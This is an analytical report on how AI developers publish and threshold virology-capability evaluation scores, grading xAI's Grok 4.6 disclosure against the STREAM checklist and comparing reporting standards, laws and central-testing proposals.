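Anthropic relies more on judgement. It found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds, but still applied protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3. It had taken a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.

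Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its weapons thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a particular threat scenario. Meta rated its model Muse Spark high risk without safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to such a scenario. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. Anyone comparing companies' ratings therefore needs to check whether each rating takes safeguards into account.

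The companies disagree partly about the burden of proof. Suppose two companies both estimate from the same evidence a 20% chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon. If one adds protections whenever the chance is above 10% and the other waits until it is above 50%, they will classify the same model differently. Anthropic and Meta have acted when they couldn't rule out the danger, whereas Google pointed to specific things its model failed to do. None of them publishes a probability, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about the evidence and how much is about caution.

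A model's risk classification also doesn't predict how the model behaves. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their refusal test in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.5 did, although Google had given its model the lower risk classification.

### xAI's missing threshold

xAI's conclusion about Grok 4.6 is the hardest to check. In the model card, xAI describes VCT as a "safety-threshold evaluation" and states that Grok is below the thresholds on dual-use knowledge. It refers readers to its framework for the thresholds themselves. But xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect six weeks before the card, gives no threshold for VCT or for any other test. It mentions risk tiers and safety margins without putting numbers on them.

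In the December 2025 version, xAI named VCT, WMDP and BioLP-Bench as tests it used, but its only numerical threshold for biology and chemistry was for refusals. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in the internal set that xAI had built with SecureBio. The company planned to add thresholds for other tests, but in the 2026 version it removed the one-in-20 rule and the names of the tests.

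Grok 4.6 would probably have passed the old rule, since it answered none of the dangerous requests in xAI's current internal sets. But xAI's threshold on dual-use knowledge can't be a rule about refusals, because xAI measured that knowledge with the production safeguards off. Grok's VCT score of 67% is three times the expert average and more than twice OpenAI's threshold. Either xAI has set an unpublished threshold above 67%, or it uses the score as one part of a wider judgement. Its 2026 framework allows the second option, since the company can consider other evidence, such as testing by human experts.

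xAI adds that the results indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". This is a claim about people who already have scientific training, whereas OpenAI's 31% threshold is for help to novices. A trained virologist might gain little from a model that a novice would find very useful, so the two companies could both be right about the same score. But xAI should then explain what it concluded about novices. Publishing the number would also help, and it wouldn't tell an attacker anything.

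The same refusal threshold can be strict on one set of questions and lenient on another, so the number alone isn't enough. In July 2026, an earlier model, Grok 4.20, answered 32% of the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test, far above the 5% threshold in xAI's old refusal rule. This doesn't show that xAI broke its rule, because the rule applied to a different set of questions.

### The case for rough comparison

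The best argument for comparing imperfect scores is that many decisions don't require a precise ranking. A regulator may only need to know whether a model is well above expert level, and a published score is often enough to determine that, even without full details of how the company ran the test.

Let M be the largest error that differences in method could plausibly cause. A published score S is clearly above a threshold T if

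S − M > T

For Grok 4.6, a cautious choice for M is 24 points, the drop in o1's score from OpenAI's early version of VCT to SecureBio's version. Subtracting 24 points from Grok 4.6's score leaves 43.4%, well above both the 22.1% expert average and OpenAI's 31%. Grok 4.6 therefore very likely exceeds the level at which OpenAI would count a result on this test as a warning sign, whichever format xAI used.

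The same calculation can't establish that Grok is better than GPT-5.5, because their scores are 15 points apart, which is less than 24. So comparing a score with a threshold can be informative even when comparing two companies' scores isn't.

Rough comparison also helps readers spot unusual decisions. They can see that xAI reports the highest VCT score of the four companies and the least specific threshold, and they can ask xAI to explain. Without the comparison, they would have only each company's assurance that it had followed its own policy. If outsiders waited for perfectly matched tests, they could say almost nothing about models that people are already using.

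### The case against

The strongest objection is that the errors are systematic. A developer that works hard to draw out its model's abilities and tests a helpful-only version will tend to report a higher score than one that runs a quick test with the safeguards on. If newspapers and governments treat the higher score as a sign of danger, they penalise the more careful developer and give the others a reason to test less thoroughly.

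Missing scores can do even more harm. A company that publishes no biological test results won't appear near the top of a table and may not appear at all. The Future of Life Institute found no such results for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral Large 3. A reader who looks only at published scores may conclude that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are the ones to worry about, even though nobody has published what the others can do. This matters more for open-weight models, because a user who downloads one can remove its refusal training and run it without a company's filter.

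Scores also become less informative about risk as they rise. When every leading model outperforms the experts, another ten points on VCT may matter less to an attacker than weak safeguards or access to a laboratory. A table sorted by VCT score therefore emphasizes a difference that may no longer be important.

These objections are convincing against league tables, especially those that omit the method and the companies with no results. They are much weaker against comparing each score with a stated threshold. That comparison doesn't require ranking companies, and evaluators using it would ask the company about a missing score rather than take it as a good sign. But it works only if the company publishes both the score and the threshold. Of the four companies in the table above, only OpenAI gives a specific threshold for VCT that an outsider can apply.

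## Proposed and required reporting rules

Most of the details missing from model cards, such as the answer format behind Grok 4.6's VCT score, would each take a sentence to publish. Several organisations have proposed rules about which details developers and outside testers should report. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on this, but the laws are much less specific than the voluntary proposals.

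### How STREAM works

STREAM, the 2025 checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed proposal. McCaslin wrote it with seven co-authors from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. They started from a checklist that one of them had already used on companies' test reports, then collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

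The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): which danger the test concerns and which scores would be worrying
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): the questions, the answer format and the grader
- Model elicitation (3): the model version, its safeguards and the methods used to bring out its ability
- Model performance (3): the score, its uncertainty and results under other conditions
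- Baseline performance (5): human scores, or a substitute for them
- Results interpretation (5): what the company concluded and how it got there

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report scores 1 if it meets the minimum and all or most of the further requirements, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it doesn't meet the minimum. Graders score each test separately, but they can score the five interpretation criteria once for the whole card.

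McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks throughout to give enough information for independent scrutiny. This is a high standard, since even the best-described test in the three 2025 cards that Reed and colleagues graded met only about half of the criteria that applied to it, counting partial credit.

The information must also be in the card itself. A developer that cites SecureBio's paper for the human score on VCT, without repeating the score, gets no credit for reporting it. The rule is sensible because a reader who has to look up the original paper may not notice that the developer has since changed the test.

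### The criteria that affect comparison

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used | How many questions the model answered | For a subset, the size of the whole test and how the tester chose the questions |
| Format and scoring | The answer format, including which variant if there are several | Scoring details that could change the result, and any departure from the test-maker's recommended method, with a reason |
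| Model version | Which version, whether it matches the released one, and whether its safeguards were complete | If the tester used only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs |
| Safeguards and refusals | Which safeguards were on, and whether the tester tried to get around them | How hard the tester tried, or why not, and how far refusals affected the result |
| Elicitation | The prompts, sampling method, tools and harness, in brief | The same in detail, with limits on time or computing |
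| Summary score | The most suitable statistic, such as the average or the maximum | A reason for choosing it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Alternative conditions | Results with, for example, different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Clearly labelled figures, or a reason for having none |
| Human baseline (three criteria) | Who took the test, their scores, and the time and resources they had | How the tester recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty, and differences from the model's test |
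| No human baseline (two criteria) | A reason, and another way to interpret the score | Support for both |

The format rule is directly relevant to VCT, since McCaslin and colleagues use single-select and multiple-select questions as their example of variants that a developer must distinguish. For open-ended tests, other criteria cover which AI model grades the answers, what instructions it has, and whether anyone has compared its marks with those of human experts. Those details would help explain why xAI's scores on open-ended ProtocolQA are so much higher than OpenAI's.

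STREAM gives developers a lot of freedom in their methods. One company could report its average over five attempts and another its best of five, and both could get full marks. STREAM also has no rule for scoring refusals, so one company could count them as wrong and another could leave them out, as long as both explained what they did.

Two of the interpretation criteria would make it harder for a company to adjust its conclusion after seeing the results. The first is that the company states what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, an imaginary developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing and commits to raising the model's risk tier if at least three are met. The second is that the company states how long its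 safety team had to consider the results before release.

### Grading Grok 4.6's VCT score

xAI's Grok 4.6 card covers VCT in two sentences and a table with two accuracy figures. The grades below apply STREAM's wording to the criteria that affect comparison. Settings stated elsewhere in the card also count, so the entry gets credit for stating the checkpoint and the safeguards.

| Criterion | What xAI published | Grade |
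|---|---|---|
| Questions used | Nothing | 0 |
| Format and scoring | "Accuracy", with no answer format | 0 |
| Model version | The final deployed checkpoint, without production safeguards | 1 |
| Safeguards and refusals | Production safeguards off, no refusal count | 0.5 |
| Elicitation | "High" reasoning effort | 0 |
| Summary score | 67.4%, with no reason for the choice of statistic | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | 0 |
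| Alternative conditions | Nothing | 0 |
| Reason for having no human baseline | Nothing | 0 |
| Another way to interpret the score | Grok 4.5's score, and thresholds without numbers | 0 |

The total is 2 out of 10, but two of the grades are debatable. If "production safeguards" doesn't cover the model's learned refusals, a reader can't tell which safeguards were on, and that grade should be 0. A generous grader might give half a point for the comparison with Grok 4.5, though STREAM allows a comparison with another model mainly for developers whose models are well behind the best, and a reader can't tell from Grok 4.5's score whether either model is dangerous. A reasonable total is between 1.5 and 2.5.

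xAI could fix most of this in about a hundred words. It would need to give the number of questions, the answer format, the tools, the number of runs, a confidence interval and the number of refusals. It could add the expert average of 22.1%, with a note that the experts answered only questions in their own specialities. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. xAI already reports one such detail for BixBench, where it notes that the model had analysis tools by default.

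### What a good grade would mean

STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a low grade doesn't mean that Grok 4.6 is dangerous or that xAI ran the test badly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A company could run a poor test, describe its flaws fully and get full marks. OpenAI's protein-binding test, whose software revealed a hint, could have earned the same grade as a flawless test described equally well.

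Full marks for reporting wouldn't by themselves make two scores comparable. If xAI disclosed that it had used single-select questions, readers would know that Grok 4.6's 67.4% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% came from different tasks, but they couldn't convert one score into the other. If xAI instead disclosed that it had used all 322 questions with SecureBio's strict scoring, the main reason to doubt the fifteen-point gap would disappear.

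No developer appears to have stated in a model card that it follows STREAM. Version 1 appears to be the only version so far, although McCaslin and colleagues planned to update it. Some companies' reporting has still become closer to the standard. For example, OpenAI now publishes a threshold for each of its own biological tests, but there is no evidence that STREAM was the reason.

### The Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers

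The AI companies' own industry body takes a more cautious approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information by who should see it:

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, general method, an example question with hazardous details removed, accuracy, human scores, limitations |
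| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, elicitation |
| 3 | The developer and others who need to act on the information | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

The main difference from STREAM is over elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put these in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish a rough description, such as how many hours they spent or that the model had tools. That would help a reader judge whether the developer made a serious effort, but comparing two VCT scores also requires the effort setting and the number of attempts.

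The tiers also call for more disclosure about public tests than about restricted ones. A company that runs WMDP should publish its methods in full, because anyone can download the questions. VCT's questions are restricted, so a company could reasonably argue that a general description is enough. Readers would then have less detail on the one biological test that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all report.

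Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. By that standard, xAI should give more detail about Grok 4.6, which it places below its thresholds, than OpenAI gives about Astra, which OpenAI already treats as High risk. The standard makes sense because a company that wrongly claims a model lacks an ability may also leave out safeguards the model needs.

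### AEF-1 and outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside testing organisations, founded and chaired by the non-profit Transluce. It published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. These cover access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, published methods and the handling of sensitive information.

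SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has described how it complies. It discloses which tests it ran, the harness, tools and settings it used, and which versions of the model it had access to and for how long. If that access was too limited for a proper assessment, SecureBio says so in the public report.

These are most of the details a reader needs to compare scores. But AEF-1 is for outside evaluators, so it doesn't apply to tests that a company runs on its own model, such as those that produced xAI's 67.4% and Anthropic's 58% on VCT.

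AEF-1 has also drawn criticism for its independence rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Better disclosure could fix those gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if nobody pays them, and this problem is harder to fix.

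The AI Evaluator Forum has since published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its more than one hundred signatories ask companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, and with which they have no other significant business. The signatories also want evaluators to keep editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. A company that accepted these terms could no longer decide which of the evaluators' results the public sees.

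### Government guidance

The European Union and nine national governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have no shared rule on model cards. Their joint network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published advice for outside evaluators on testing. The advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, was completed in July 2026 and isn't binding.

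The guidance separates how a tester scores answers from how the tester obtains them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the goal is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. For VCT, SecureBio's strict scoring should therefore apply to every model, but xAI and OpenAI needn't use identical prompts.

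Testers should also report reasoning effort, safeguards, the number of attempts and the uncertainty, and they should not refine their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. With VCT's 322 questions, that would leave between 64 and 97. At a score of about 50%, the standard error would be

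√(0.25 / 97) ≈ 0.051 to √(0.25 / 64) ≈ 0.063

or five to six points, compared with 2.8 for the full set. The result would be fairer but much less precise, and companies that chose different final questions would have another mismatch. The network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a better solution for VCT would be to tune the prompts on questions from a different virology test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends that evaluators be open by default and disclose the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It advises them to withhold hazardous questions and techniques for defeating safeguards, but they can describe how they built and checked a test and give invented examples. ISED also proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted organisations and the developer, much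 like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.

In the United States, NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests, and took public comments on it until 31 March 2026. In July, it released a separate draft on documenting AI models and datasets. According to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026), that draft includes practical templates. NIST plans to submit the finished version to standards bodies as a proposal for a voluntary standard.

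### What laws and public commitments require

A law could make scores easier to compare by specifying which tests to use, standardizing their settings or requiring companies to publish their scores. None of the main laws and commitments specifies a test such as VCT or common settings for running one.

| Rule | Force | Public scores | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | A summary of results | The public; a state emergency office receives summaries about risks from internal use |
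| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | A summary of results | The public; a state office receives some further information |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the binding AI Act | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Not part of its announced deadlines | Outside auditors |

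SB 53 also requires the summary to cover the role of outside evaluators. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and explain why. Requiring only a summary gives developers a lot of discretion over how much to report. For example, xAI's statement that Grok 4.6 is below its thresholds would probably count as a summary of a result even without the 67.4% figure.

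SB 53 could still make voluntary standards more influential. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they take account of national and international standards and accepted industry practice. If STREAM or NIST's guide became accepted practice, these developers would have to address it, though they could do so by explaining why they do something else.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and the replication requirement appears to have been dropped. Even the earlier version would not have required developers to publish these records.

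The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Of these laws, it comes closest to requiring a common protocol, but it doesn't specify one. The Code of Practice adds that companies must make their evaluations valid and reproducible and make a serious effort to elicit a model's abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta declined to sign.

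Companies that follow the Code send the AI Office a report with their evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office may therefore have enough detail to compare the companies' VCT scores, while the public has only the model cards. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. Fortune (2026) reports that some people interpret the Act and the Code as requiring something close to independent auditors. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what would qualify someone for that work.

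In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check how xAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but readers would benefit only if the findings were published.

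More rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. An audit can establish that a company tested its model properly even if the score can't be compared with other companies' scores, so these proposals would also need reporting rules.

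### Objections to standard reporting

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that they could help an attacker, either by containing hazardous information or by drawing attention to something a model does unusually well. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out a sensitive detail if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it in the card. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that outside assessments can help confirm a company's safety claims.

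This arrangement works well for checking one company's methods, but less well for comparing two companies. If one institute confirms that OpenAI's elicitation was thorough and another confirms the same for xAI, the two companies could still have used very different methods. For a comparison, the same body would have to see both sets of details and state whether they match. This problem should be rare for VCT, because the settings that matter most for comparison aren't hazardous.

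A more practical concern is the amount of reporting required. Each multiple-choice test with a human baseline has 15 criteria, and the card has five more on interpretation, so a card with ten such tests would need up to 155 answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers can describe shared settings once and that many criteria take only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for information the company already has, but weaker for new work, such as recruiting experts for a human baseline. STREAM does let a company explain why it didn't do this.

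That flexibility strengthens the objection about box-ticking. A company can get full marks on alternative conditions by saying that it tested none and explaining why. This is honest and useful to readers, but a company could then earn a high total largely by explaining what it left out. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking for specific facts, such as the question-writers' experience. That helps, but people should look at the individual grades instead of ranking companies by the total.

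A reporting rule also can't stop a company from cheating. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, as a reason for stronger transparency. But the company already faced official tests with detailed rules, so the case supports independent checks at least as much as fuller reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A company with an impressive certificate might face fewer questions about what the assessors examined.

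Companies may also want to protect commercial secrets. A prompt or harness that raises a model's score can be valuable, and competitors read model cards, so a company has a fair reason to withhold a custom harness. But it can report the number of questions, and that its model had web search and ten attempts, without publishing its code. For details that stay secret, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests letting evaluators work under confidentiality agreements, on company-managed devices and with limits on what they can copy. It also warns that too much control over the evaluators' notes could make the assessment less credible.

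Finally, standards could keep weak tests in use. If a law had required every developer to report WMDP-Bio in 2024, companies would still be publishing scores near 90% on a test that hardly separates the best models, and some might train their models to do well on it. ISED warns that rigid standards can encourage this kind of gaming, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question among governments.

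STREAM avoids the problem by naming no tests, but as a result two companies can both follow it and have no test in common. A better rule would name a test for a limited period, such as two years, and require companies to run the old and new tests together once before switching. The law itself would only need to specify who chooses the test.

### Disclosure, a common protocol or central testing

Full disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce. Each company keeps its own methods but publishes them, so nobody has to agree on the best way to test a model. Readers can then see whether scores are comparable, and often they won't be. Disclosure is useful even then, because other researchers can find mistakes and companies can copy each other's better methods.

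A common protocol would remove the differences between companies' tests instead of describing them. For VCT, every company could run all 322 questions ten times without tools, apply SecureBio's strict scoring, and report refusals separately. This would produce 3,220 answers per model, which a computer can grade. Reasoning effort is the hardest setting to standardise because xAI's "high" and OpenAI's "xhigh" are names each company chose, not measured amounts of computing. The protocol could require the highest setting available to customers, or limit the length of the model's reasoning.

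A fixed protocol might still underestimate a model that needs different prompts or tools. Companies could therefore publish one score under the common protocol, for comparing models, and another from their best attempt at elicitation (drawing out the model's abilities), for judging danger. This fits the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to keep scoring constant and let elicitation depend on the purpose. Readers could also see from the gap between the two scores how much elicitation mattered.

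Under both these approaches, companies still grade their own models. Central testing removes that problem by giving one independent body the questions, the models and control over the results. NIST has started such a programme, called AI Technology Evaluation. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that nobody outside NIST has seen. ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, reports that NIST will test every model on the same data with the same metrics and make the results public. But NIST says the first three tasks are about analysing images, so the programme doesn't yet help anyone compare virology scores.

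For biology, SecureBio's tests are the nearest equivalent, but developers decide what access SecureBio gets. A central body would need the right to test each model without its safeguards before release, and enough staff to do so on the companies' schedules. Its mistakes would also matter more, because one faulty answer key would affect every published comparison.

The other difficulty is funding. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a body to handle accreditation and funding. Either could make an evaluator's income depend less on any one developer's goodwill. Brundage (2026) argues more generally for stronger outside scrutiny, noting that AI systems receive less than consumer products or company accounts do. According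 to Fortune, Brundage's plan has several levels of assurance, and the lowest, which involves some outside testing but limited access, resembles what the leading companies allow today.

Central testing would give the most reliable comparisons, but it depends on access rights and funding that don't exist yet. A common protocol for VCT could start with the next round of model cards. SecureBio already has the questions, the scoring rule and a human baseline, and OpenAI's latest cards use those 322 questions and strict scoring. Anthropic and xAI would have to confirm that they do the same, or rerun the test.
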